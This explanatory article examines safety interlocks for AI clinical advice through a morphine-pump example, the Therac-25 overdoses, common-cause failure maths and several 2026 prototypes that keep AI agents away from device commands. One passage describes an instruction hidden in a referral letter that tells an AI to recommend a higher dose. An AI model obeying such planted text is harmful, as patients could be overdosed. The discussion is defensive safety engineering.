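# Hardware safety interlocks for AI clinical decision support: speed, fail-safe design and evidence of benefit

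## What is a hardware safety interlock, and where can it act on an AI system's advice?

A safety interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless specified safety conditions are met. In radiotherapy, a switch on the treatment room door cuts the beam as soon as anyone opens the door. On anaesthesia machines, a mechanical linkage prevents two anaesthetic vaporisers from being open at once. An interlock is hardware-enforced when a circuit or mechanical part prevents the action and the software it guards against cannot change or bypass it. Some engineers argue that medical AI needs hardware-enforced interlocks because a safety check written in software can fail together with the software it checks. How far this argument applies depends on whether the AI system takes actions or gives advice.

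Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, such as a diagnosis, a warning or a dose. Used more loosely, the term can cover anything from reminders to documentation templates, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which of these programs it regulates as medical devices. A closed-loop device, by contrast, measures the patient and adjusts treatment without waiting for a person. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives as examples ventilators that adjust the oxygen supply based on the patient's blood oxygen, and systems that set insulin delivery from glucose readings.

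For example, a patient recovering from abdominal surgery might have a bedside pump that delivers 1 milligram of morphine an hour, plus small extra doses when the patient presses a button. An AI system reads the patient's record, including pain scores, blood tests and oxygen readings, and recommends a new rate to the ward doctor. Too much morphine slows breathing and can stop it. The system might misplace a decimal point and recommend 20 milligrams an hour, a rate no ward would intend, instead of 2. Or it might recommend 2 milligrams an hour, an ordinary rate, for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Failing kidneys clear morphine's active by-products slowly, so these build up over the following hours and weaken the patient's breathing. Either error could kill the patient, but the safeguards that might stop them are very different.

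### From the recommendation to the patient

A hospital can catch a bad recommendation before clinicians see it. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for managing the safety of radiology AI, describes several checks on a model's output. The software can compare several independent models' results on the same scan, check the model's uncertainty estimate, or test the result against a simple rule, such as whether an estimated volume falls within the expected range. If the result fails, the hospital's AI platform withholds it and alerts the manufacturer.

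The monitor is the part of an interlock that determines whether an output or a patient's state is unsafe. Here it is the set of checks on the scan result. Nullification is any automatic response that keeps an unsafe output from taking effect, by blocking, holding or replacing it. Here it is the holding back of the result. For the morphine pump, a rule against any rate above 5 milligrams an hour would nullify the decimal error but not the kidney error. In products at the time, Cardoso and colleagues found output checks "only seldom in place".

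Once the recommendation is on the screen, software can still attach a warning to it. The FDA's decision support guidance mentions a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. A similar notice could show the patient's kidney results beside the proposed morphine rate. This would be the best chance so far of catching the kidney error, but it would work only if the doctor read it.

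The doctor is the next safeguard, and US regulation relies heavily on this. Under the law that the FDA guidance interprets, decision support software avoids regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must support a health professional's decision, and it must let that professional independently review the basis of the advice and not rely mainly on the software. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the last condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. One of its examples of regulated software is a program that reads hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates. An opioid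 adviser that worked from the same readings would probably count as a device too.

If the doctor accepts the advice, the order goes into the hospital's electronic ordering system. This system can impose a hard stop, a software block that prevents a clinician from completing an order or allows it only after a demanding extra step. For example, it might refuse any morphine rate above the ward's maximum until a pharmacist approves it. That would stop the decimal error, but it would not stop the kidney error unless a rule also linked morphine orders to kidney tests. Such a rule is possible because the ordering system usually has access to both.

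A nurse then programs the pump, or the hospital's network sends the settings to it. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in a chapter of *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the limits already built into pumps for patient-controlled pain relief. These pumps check their settings against a drug library, which is a stored list of permitted values, cap the size of each button dose and enforce a minimum interval between doses. According to the chapter, patients still receive overdoses when someone misprograms the pump, overestimates the most a patient can tolerate or loads the drug at the wrong concentration, or when someone other than the patient presses the button. The pump controls the volume of liquid but does not detect the drug's concentration, so if the bag holds morphine at five times the expected strength, a permitted rate delivers five times the intended dose. Between 2005 and 2009,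 the FDA received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps of all types.

The last place to intervene is at the patient. In a design by Lee and colleagues, a pulse oximeter (a clip-on sensor) measures heart rate and blood oxygen and sends the readings to a controller that can stop the infusion pump. The design defines a "critical" region of readings, which indicates imminent danger, and a wider "alarming" region around it. The controller stops the pump as soon as the readings enter the alarming region, which must be wide enough that the pump always stops before they reach the critical region. If the alarming region is too wide, the pump stops needlessly and the patient is left in pain.

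This interlock does not need information about the AI system's reasoning, or even about whether an AI system was involved. It is the only safeguard on the route that could catch the kidney error even if nobody had foreseen it, provided the oxygen readings fall early enough. However, it acts only after the drug has begun to do harm.

A safe state is the condition a system moves to when it detects danger or a fault. In this design, the safe state is a stopped pump. The patient may be in more pain, but for a reasonable time that is the lesser risk. Lee and colleagues point out that other treatments may have no safe state. Stopping an insulin pump, for example, is not safe by default, because high blood glucose is also harmful.

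### What hardware can bound and what it cannot judge

Hardware limits work on physical quantities. A circuit can compare a flow rate with a maximum, and a shutter can block a beam. *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) describes an interlock on a low-cost programmable chip, suitable for magnetic resonance imaging equipment, that monitors measurements such as voltages and temperatures and trips according to preset severity rules. An interlock can also make one device wait for another. In laser throat surgery, the beam can accidentally cut into the breathing tube, where concentrated oxygen then feeds a rapid fire. Zhao and Yang (2017), in *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, describe a computer that supervises both the ventilator and the laser. It commands the ventilator to block the oxygen, waits for the ventilator's acknowledgement,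 and only then signals the laser to turn on. Although the supervising computer runs software, it enforces a physical condition that a sensor can confirm.

A hardware interlock can't check a written diagnosis, because no sensor can tell a correct sentence from a wrong one. If the AI system tells the doctor that a patient is drowsy from lack of sleep when the cause is morphine, hardware could blank the screen, but something with medical knowledge, in practice a person or another program, would first have to recognise the error. Running the second program on its own chip would protect it from some of the first program's faults, but its medical judgement could still be wrong.

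When a person reads an AI system's advice, a physical interlock can act only later, on the device that carries out the treatment. Often there is no such device. A doctor can wrongly send a patient home on the system's advice, or a nurse can hand over a pill, without using any machine. The FDA divides the errors that automation bias causes into following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. An interlock can't prevent the second kind, such as a missed diagnosis, because it only blocks actions.

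Even when the AI's advice passes through a pump, limiting the dose is different from judging whether it is right. *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) is explicit about this distinction. It proposes a lookup-table circuit that confines an AI system to a fixed set of pre-wired actions. The medical example has five: alert a physician, give drug A, give drug B, escalate, or do nothing. If the AI misreads the patient and its output maps to drug A when drug B was right, the circuit gives drug A.

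The morphine pump has the same problem. A hardware cap of 5 milligrams an hour physically prevents the decimal error but not the kidney error. Lowering the cap to 1 milligram would block both, but would also deny adequate relief to patients who need more. Lee and colleagues note that opioid needs vary widely between patients. A limit fixed for everyone therefore has to be high enough for those who need the most.

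The cap would matter more if the hospital connected the AI system directly to the pump. Together they would form a closed-loop device, and the doctor and the ordering system would no longer check the AI's output before it affected the patient. So far, the US FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the agency asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with it.

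### From warnings to fixed limits

The safeguards along this route differ in how hard they are to get past, and in how far they have got into ordinary care.

| Safeguard | In the morphine example | What it lets through | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice beside the proposed rate that kidney function is poor | Anything the clinician decides to order anyway | Routine |
| Hard stop | The ordering system refuses a rate above the ward maximum without a pharmacist's approval | Harmful orders that break no rule | Routine in electronic ordering, whether or not an AI system suggested the order |
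| Independent software check on separate hardware | The pump checks the rate against its drug library, or a controller stops the pump when oxygen falls | Harmful settings within the limits, and anything a fault in the check itself misses | Routine as drug libraries; uncommon as a check on AI output |
| Fixed electronic or mechanical limit | A pump mechanism that cannot exceed a set flow | Harmful doses below the limit | Routine on some treatment machines; only proposed as a limit on AI |

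Researchers have tested warnings and hard stops in clinical trials, though mostly on orders that no AI system had suggested. The drug library in the table already checks a rate on a separate machine from the one that recommended it, so it gives some protection against a faulty AI adviser, even though its designers meant it to catch human mistakes.

Checks designed for AI from the start are at an earlier stage. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that lets AI agents read the state of medical devices and propose new settings but never passes a command to a device. When an agent proposes 45% oxygen for a simulated ventilator, the gateway confirms that the figure is within the permitted range of 21% to 100%, marks the proposal as needing human approval, and takes no further action. In the tests, no agent request led to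 a device command. This is useful, but software alone enforces it, and the guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the code or the computer it runs on. The range check also does very little to establish whether a setting suits the patient, since 45% is within the range for everyone. Nor does the gateway prevent a clinician who has read the proposal from turning the ventilator's dial by hand.

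Hardware limits designed specifically for AI exist only as designs. Sudhakar's circuit has not reached the prototype stage. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting authorisation limits in hardware while keeping the reasoning in adaptable software, but it concerns autonomous systems in general, not medicine. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper that draws on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, found no widely adopted organisational practices for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI tools. The number of safeguards in the table that a given recommendation passes through therefore depends a good deal on the hospital.

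Lee and colleagues observed in 2016 that medical device manufacturers were moving many functions, including safety interlocks, from hardware into software. The pulse-oximeter interlock is an example, since its controller is a program that receives readings and sends commands over a network. The best-known warning about this shift is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. It relied on software for protection that earlier models had built into hardware.

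## Why might software checks not be enough?

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that treats tumours with electron beams or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed it, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died as a result. Leveson and Turner compiled the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

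The machine had two modes, and a turntable rotated the equipment for each into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread a relatively weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times as strong hit a target, which converted the electrons to X-rays, and a filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive a huge dose.

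On the previous model, the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. The computer only made the machine more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the old hardware safeguards. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from earlier models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because, according to the company, testing had reduced them. The analysis still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

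On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. Stoppages were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose), but later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same kind of correction led to a second fatal overdose at the clinic.

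The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. Leveson and Turner explain that several parts of the program ran at once and exchanged information through shared variables. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, one task marked data entry as complete. A second task read the mode, set the beam's strength to match, and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steer the beam. It was supposed to check for corrections during this time, but after setting the first magnet, the program cleared the flag that enabled the check. The task therefore missed any correction that the operator began and finished in the rest of the eight seconds. A third task, which positioned the turntable, picked up the correction. This left the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons, and the software apparently did not compare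 the two settings.

AECL's engineers ran tests for a day after the first Tyler accident but could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help, but he first had to practise until he could type fast enough.

The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different error, in a safety check. The software checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. The set-up routine added one to this variable each time it ran, which was hundreds of times before a treatment. The variable was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. The turntable was still in the position for aiming the machine with an ordinary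 light, and the beam came on with no target in its path.

A separate sensor might have prevented this. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant to the clinic recommended that a device independent of the computer verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for the same thing in November 1985. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL did not install one at the time. If AECL had installed a sensor wired to block the beam, the overflowing variable would probably not have mattered.

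The Therac-20 had the same race condition that killed two people on the Therac-25, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the result was only a blown fuse. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the centre's Therac-20 as often as three times a week when new students were using it, then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the bug.

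This comparison is strong evidence that independent hardware can stop a software error from injuring patients, though it isn't a controlled experiment because the two machines differed in other ways. But because the hardware had kept the bug from injuring anyone on the Therac-20, nobody recognised it, and AECL reused the software in the Therac-25, which lacked the same protection.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cursor-up key's cap and disable the switch underneath with electrical tape. Its later plan, which the FDA reviewed, included a new circuit that would shut off the beam independently of the software if it detected too strong a pulse. In the published debate *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills*, Moseley, Park and Wang (2026) write that one lasting effect on the industry was that manufacturers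 made beam monitoring and control independent of activities such as logging and the user interface.

### How a check fails with the system it guards

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both a system and its safeguard. The Therac-25 was prone to such failures because the software that ran the treatment also performed many of the safety checks. The same can happen with an AI adviser. Separating the check from the adviser takes several steps.

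Suppose a hospital adds a software check to reject any dose from the morphine adviser that is too high for the patient's weight. If the check is part of the same program as the adviser, a crash can stop both. Giving the check its own protected memory prevents the adviser from overwriting the check's data, but both still depend on one processor unless the check runs on a second one.

Suppose a nurse records a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms. The adviser recommends more than twice the right dose, and the check reads the same record and accepts the dose. Running the two programs on separate computers would not prevent this. To catch the error, the check would need another source of data, such as a scale built into the bed. Even then, if the same developers wrote both programs, they might have overlooked the effect of failing kidneys in both.

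A mechanical cap on the pump's flow avoids these shared weaknesses. It doesn't use the patient's weight, so a wrong weight can't affect it, but it also can't adjust the limit for a small patient.

Even a small overlap can greatly reduce the benefit of a second safeguard. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 in 1,000 dangers. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same danger is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000. But suppose that 1% of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats both. Reliability engineers call this share β (beta). If p is the chance that one safeguard misses, the chance that both miss is:

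βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term, for the shared cause, is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The second, for independent misses that coincide, is just under 1 in 1,000,000. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, roughly eleven times the risk with fully independent safeguards. If β were 10%, the pair would miss about 1 in 10,000 dangers, which is only ten times better than one safeguard alone.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The effort would be better spent removing that cause. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a medical system, and β is hard to estimate before an accident.

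### How the standards treat software failure

The third edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, was published in 2019 and sets an order of preference for risk controls. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on safety information and training last. For the morphine pump, a safer design might be a bag that holds too little morphine to kill anyone. An interlock would be a protective measure, and the notice about kidney function would be safety information. The standard therefore ranks an interlock above a warning, but it doesn't rank hardware above software, since a protective measure can use either.

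IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, deals with software failure more directly. It was published in 2006 and amended in 2015, and its committee has since worked on a second edition. The amended version divides software into three safety classes: class C could contribute to death or serious injury, class B could contribute to a lesser injury, and class A poses no unacceptable risk. Manufacturers must do more to design, test and document software in the higher-risk classes.

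To choose the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail (a probability of 1). It then assesses what harm could follow, counting only risk controls outside the software system, so an effective external control can lower the class. The 2006 text required this to be a hardware control, but the 2015 amendment also allows others, such as an independent software system or a clinical procedure.

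An AI adviser that controlled the morphine pump directly would probably fall into class C. A flow cap could justify a lower class only if it prevented serious injury in every patient, and the 5-milligram cap from the earlier example would not.

One reason to assume that software is certain to fail is that engineers have no agreed method for calculating how likely it is to fail. AECL supplied a figure anyway, 4 in a billion, and the Therac-25 accidents still happened. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the accidents, Leveson (2017) reports that the use of such figures continued over the next 30 years. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability estimate to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur.

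### What AI adds to the problem

The Therac-25's engineers could have written a simple rule that the strong beam must never come on without the target in place. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for correct medical advice, so developers test AI systems on samples of cases. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer? (2026)*, a preprint about AI agents in medicine, argues that the usual guardrails for such systems come with a pass rate on a test set but no guarantee for other inputs.

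A guardrail that makes no errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate assumes that future patients will resemble those in the test, but hospitals change their drugs and procedures, and rare combinations of illnesses may never appear in a sample.

Siegel's *Complete escape register catalog* (2026), a supplement to a preprint on PharmMesh, records such problems in detail. PharmMesh is an experimental system in which six AI agents, each running on a large language model, prepare medication advice for a pharmacist. Conventional program code checks the agents' work. All the patients in the tests were synthetic.

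The agents sometimes gave different answers from the same record. They calculated one patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another. In a case of digoxin poisoning, the agent assigned to challenge the advice raised no objection in 6 of 16 runs. The developers added a fixed rule that forces the highest urgency rating when a patient's blood digoxin level is too high and the patient has symptoms of poisoning, whatever the agents conclude.

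But developers can remove fixed rules by accident. PharmMesh had a check for the dangerous combination of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, which can cause severe bleeding. In February 2026, the developers removed this check by mistake while reorganising the code to make its safety rules more general. A test case involving an 86-year-old patient with kidney disease and a urinary infection revealed the problem.

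The developers restored the check and added a broader one. If a patient takes two or more drugs, the final text must now contain a term such as "drug interaction" or "contraindicated with". The new check should catch advice that ignores interactions, but it would pass a sentence that wrongly called a combination safe. Siegel reports a related failure in which the developers had written code that calculated age correctly but had not connected it to the agents that needed it.

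Any program can lose a check in this way. The risk is greater for AI systems that change often, because each update can introduce a mistake, and a new version of the model may behave differently even if the checks stay the same. In PharmMesh, an improvement weakened a safeguard. The urgency rating depended on whether the challenging agent objected to the advice. When the advice got better, the agent stopped objecting, and a high-risk patient with badly outdated blood tests received the lowest urgency rating. The developers responded by adding another fixed rule.

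Freezing the software would avoid some of these surprises, but Poojary (2026) warns that formal validation of locked versions can delay fixes. The warning comes from *The Silent Risk*, a preprint on AI systems that monitor drug safety.

AI tools used to write the software can also introduce a shared cause of failure. In the debate by Moseley and colleagues, Moseley criticises "vibe coding", which means building a program by giving instructions to an AI. The same person often defines the problem, designs the program and chooses the tests, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. Park replies that the danger comes from poor review, however the code is written. Both positions support having someone else examine the check. It would also be sensible not to use one AI model to write both the adviser and its check, because it might make the same mistake in both.

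Another risk is deliberate manipulation. AI systems in hospitals may read outside text such as referral letters and patient messages. Someone could hide an instruction in a letter telling the AI to recommend a higher dose. If the check is another language model that reads the same letter, the instruction might work on both. The instruction would have no effect on a rule that only compares the final dose with a fixed limit, whether that rule is in software or a circuit. However, an attacker who took over the hospital's computers might change a software limit, while changing a mechanical one would require physical access to the pump.

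### The case for independent software

Most of these arguments support separating the AI from its safeguard, and hardware is only one way to do that. A small program on its own processor, with its own sensor and a different team of developers, could avoid most of the shared failures. IEC 62304 gives separate processors as an example of how to keep parts of a software system apart. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21, which Siegel compares with PharmMesh, allows a complex and unreliable system to operate under a simpler monitor, provided that the two have no common-cause failures.

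Independent software can also catch errors that a mechanical limit can't, such as the kidney error. Conventional code is well suited to simple calculations. Apolitical, a website for public servants, summarises a test of a system for adjusting doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic, on 30 past cases from a Malaysian hospital. The fixed calculation module was accurate every time, while the parts that relied on a language model were less consistent. Thirty cases are too few to show that the whole system is safe. But engineers can inspect a fixed formula directly, which they can't do with a language model's reasoning.

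Software checks are hard to make independent of the AI they check. By Siegel's count, 11 of PharmMesh's 29 checks are fully independent of the AI agents because they read patient data directly. The other 18 depend on the agents' output. But even the 11 are functions in the same pipeline and use the same patient record as the agents. An incorrect blood test could cause errors in both, and a careless edit could remove any of the checks. For an AI system that controls a dangerous device, a separate processor and a separate process for approving updates seem like the minimum. Adding a simple physical limit also makes sense where it would prevent the worst harm.

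Hardware would not have solved all of AECL's problems. Leveson and Turner argue that blaming the accidents on a software error alone is misleading, because organisational failures also contributed. AECL told the Yakima hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused its first patient's injury. The Tyler physicist said AECL told him it knew of no other overdoses, although it knew about Hamilton. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to check the current in the electron gun, AECL called it redundant. Operators had also learned to ignore error messages, and on some days one clinic averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions.

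A hardware interlock could have protected patients despite much of this. But AECL left such interlocks out because it was confident in its software, and a company that dismisses reports of injuries may not maintain its interlocks well either. Leveson recommends building protection into both the software and the wider system, and notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may share the failure it is supposed to guard against. Purely mechanical and electrical interlocks have also failed in other accidents.

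Separation also does not correct mistakes in the requirements, the description of what the system is supposed to do. According to Leveson, these mistakes cause nearly all accidents involving software, and coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual. An example of a requirements mistake is in PharmMesh's documentation, which has two definitions of when a warfarin patient is critical, the highest urgency rating. Under the first, a blood test must show too strong an effect and the patient must have symptoms such as bleeding. The second also requires the patient to be taking a drug that interacts with warfarin, so a bleeding patient who takes no such drug might not be rated critical. Putting the second definition into a circuit would make it harder to change by accident, but the circuit would still underrate that patient.

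## What can a hardware limit on an AI system guarantee?

A hardware limit can guarantee that an AI system never triggers an action outside a fixed set, but not that the action it triggers is right for the patient. The clearest statement of this idea is Sudhakar's March 2026 proposal for a lookup-table circuit with five medical actions. Sudhakar is an independent researcher with no funding for the work, and nobody has built a prototype.

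### A fixed set of wired actions

In this design, a camera sends images to a cheap AI chip that runs a group of small classifiers, each for one narrow question. In a hospital room, one might classify the patient's posture and another whether an oxygen mask is in place. Each classifier calculates a probability for every possible answer but sends a second chip only the number assigned to the most probable one.

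The second chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic circuits engineers configure after manufacture. It holds a table that pairs combinations of answers with actions. Its output pins connect directly to the circuits that drive the equipment, and the AI chip can reach those circuits only through the FPGA. If two classifiers point to different actions, a priority order fixed at manufacture determines which action the FPGA takes.

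The table can't list every combination of classifier outputs. Ten classifiers with five possible outputs each produce 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. The designers would list only those that require a particular action, and the circuit would send all the rest to a default, typically calling a person or doing nothing, neither of which is safe for every treatment.

Sudhakar calls the set of wired actions O. The central proposition is that, for any camera image and any state of the classifiers:

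output ∈ O

The output always belongs to the set, even if the classifiers fail, an attacker corrupts them, or the camera records something unlike any of their training images. Sudhakar assumes that the FPGA's logic works correctly, that the link between the chips carries the answers without corruption, and that the circuits that drive the equipment respond correctly to the FPGA.

Every route from the AI chip to the equipment passes through the table. The table gives exactly one action for every possible combination of answers, because any combination without its own entry leads to the default. So whatever the classifiers send, the result is one of the wired actions. This holds even if the classifiers fail, because the proof doesn't depend on how they work.

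The assumption about the link matters less than it seems to, because if interference turned one answer into another, the table would still return a wired action, though perhaps the wrong one. If interference produced a number that matches no answer, the circuit would also have to send that number to the default. The numbering needs more work, because Sudhakar encodes each answer in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values, and one of the example classifiers distinguishes 500 kinds of object.

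A fault in the FPGA or the driver circuits would be more serious, because it could switch on equipment that the table had not selected. Sudhakar leaves the analysis of such faults to future work. Engineers would also have to prevent the AI's software from rewriting the stored configuration that defines the FPGA's logic. According to *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System*, particle accelerators and magnetic resonance imaging systems already use FPGAs for interlocks.

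With this design, developers can retrain a classifier without changing the table or the wiring, so they could not repeat the mistake of PharmMesh's developers, who accidentally deleted a safeguard while improving their AI. Sudhakar still wants safety-critical devices to be recertified after such an update, because retraining changes the classifiers' accuracy.

### A permitted action can still be wrong

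The proposition does not cover whether an action suits the patient. The circuit also cannot distinguish a confident classification from a guess, because a classifier sends the same number whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. As one remedy, Sudhakar suggests giving each classifier an extra answer, "uncertain", that leads to the default.

The proposition also applies to only one output at a time. The circuit treats each camera image separately, so it could select "give drug A" for several images in a row. If each selection delivered 2 milligrams of morphine, five in a minute would deliver 10 milligrams, though each would be a permitted action. A wired version would need its own timer, like the one that spaces out doses on a patient-controlled pump.

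In a parallel case from laboratory physics, *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a language model that writes control programs for a trapped-ion experiment. A software filter between the model and the equipment enforces limits such as a cap on radio-frequency power. The filter is explicitly not meant to check whether the experiment makes sense.

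A flow ceiling on the morphine pump is the simplest limit of this kind because it permits every rate from zero up to a maximum. In the earlier example, the ceiling of 5 milligrams an hour blocks the mistaken rate of 20 milligrams an hour.

Whether the ceiling stops a tenfold error in general depends on the rate the patient should have had. If r is the intended rate, C is the ceiling and an error multiplies the rate by k, the error gets through whenever:

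k × r ≤ C

For a patient who needs 2 milligrams an hour, the 5-milligram ceiling stops any error larger than 2.5-fold. But a frail patient might need only 0.4 milligrams an hour. A tenfold error would then give 4 milligrams, which is under the ceiling.

Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested how this works with the pumps of a Helsinki intensive care unit for newborns. They set upper limits for four drugs, generally 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed deliberate errors for two imaginary babies weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. The pumps alerted for all 32 tenfold errors, but for only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors. When the researchers entered one drug's rate for another drug, the pumps alerted in 24 of 98 cases.

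A nurse could override these software limits, so a mechanical ceiling would be stricter in that respect. However, most of the software limits adjusted to the baby's weight, which a fixed ceiling can't do. For fentanyl, another opioid, the lowest usual rate for the smaller baby was 0.1 millilitres an hour at the weaker of the two concentrations tested. A tenfold error gave 1 millilitre an hour, which was still below the larger baby's limit of 1.54. A single ceiling high enough for the larger baby would therefore have let the smaller one receive ten times the intended dose.

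A ceiling on flow rate also does not catch the wrong concentration, as with the overstrength morphine bag, or the wrong drug. Patients have died from concentration errors. A normal flow rate for morphine could be an overdose if the bag held hydromorphone, an opioid several times as strong. An AI adviser could cause either error by recommending the wrong product, and the pump would still run at a normal rate.

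Estimates of how many real infusion errors a limit would stop are low but vary a lot. Husch and colleagues surveyed infusions across a hospital that used standard pumps and found 37 rate errors and 14 cases of the wrong drug. They estimated that pumps with built-in dose limits but no link to other hospital systems would have prevented one of these errors. This result appears in *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the protocol for a later study. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* cites a generally accepted estimate that dose-limit software alone can avert 28% of intravenous medication errors, but partly disputes the assumption behind it.

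Both figures describe mistakes in ordinary hospital care. An AI adviser might make a different mix of errors, so neither figure predicts how much a ceiling would help. A ceiling would be very useful if most of the AI's errors were misplaced decimal points, but it would do almost nothing if most were plausible doses given to the wrong patients.

A ceiling also does not stop the AI from recommending too little. A rate of zero is always under the maximum, even for a patient in severe pain. In Sudhakar's medical example, "no action" is one of the five wired options, so the circuit would also let the system do nothing while a patient stopped breathing. Engineers could add a minimum, which makes sense for some treatments, but a morphine pump that could not go below a certain rate would be dangerous.

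### Limits on what an AI can reach

Gerlach and Fischer's read-only gateway restricts a language model's commands instead of limiting a dose. The prototype is a Python program that uses a standard for communication between hospital devices. Its device connection has functions for finding devices and reading their state but none for changing a setting, and the program rejects any configuration that would allow changes. If a person approves one of the model's proposals, the gateway records the approval but still sends nothing.

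Gerlach and Fischer tested the requirement that no request from the model may send a command to a device or change a device's state. The tests used a simulated patient monitor and ventilator; an infusion pump appears in their design only as a possible extension. The tests read 12 data sources and made 7 tool calls, including invalid ones, while a counter recorded any attempt to operate a device. The counter stayed at zero and the device states did not change. Gerlach and Fischer also searched 17 source files for forbidden calls and found none. They describe these as finite checks, which do not prove that every possible run of the program is safe.

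A separate test measured whether language models could interpret the data correctly. Five models each did 28 tasks three times, and 414 of the 420 answers passed. In three of the six failures, the same model correctly wrote that no alarm was active but marked one as active in a machine-readable field. A program that read only that field would have reported a false alarm. The gateway can't prevent such mistakes, because it restricts commands, not statements. If the gateway were connected to the morphine pump, the model could not change the rate, but it could still tell the doctor that 2 milligrams an hour was safe for the patient with failing kidneys.

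Gerlach and Fischer don't claim that the gateway is clinically safe, works with physical devices, or is suitable for closed-loop control.

Hardware can enforce a similar restriction on communication. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal for clinics and other regulated settings that receives data through a one-way channel. The prototype uses a satellite receiver with no transmitting circuitry. A hardware data diode, a device that lets data pass along a cable in only one direction, would serve the same purpose. The terminal has no network connection, so its small AI model, with about 2 billion parameters, runs entirely on the device. The patient's phone unlocks each session by showing an optical code to the terminal's camera, and collects the results by reading a code from the terminal's screen.

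Without a network connection, an attacker elsewhere on a network can't reach the terminal, because worms and intruders spread from one connected machine to the next. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of a disconnected machine, so it is strong but narrow. It also assumes that nobody tampered with the hardware during manufacture, that the terminal checks a digital signature on all incoming data before processing it, and that the building is physically secure.

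Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed a provisional patent application on the design, report that their prototype works. They describe no clinical test and leave measurements of its speed, capacity and failures to future work. They do not claim that the design resists an attacker with unlimited physical access or that its software is free of vulnerabilities. One of their three configurations uses software to block outgoing traffic on an ordinary network connection, which they acknowledge is weaker because a software fault could reopen the connection.

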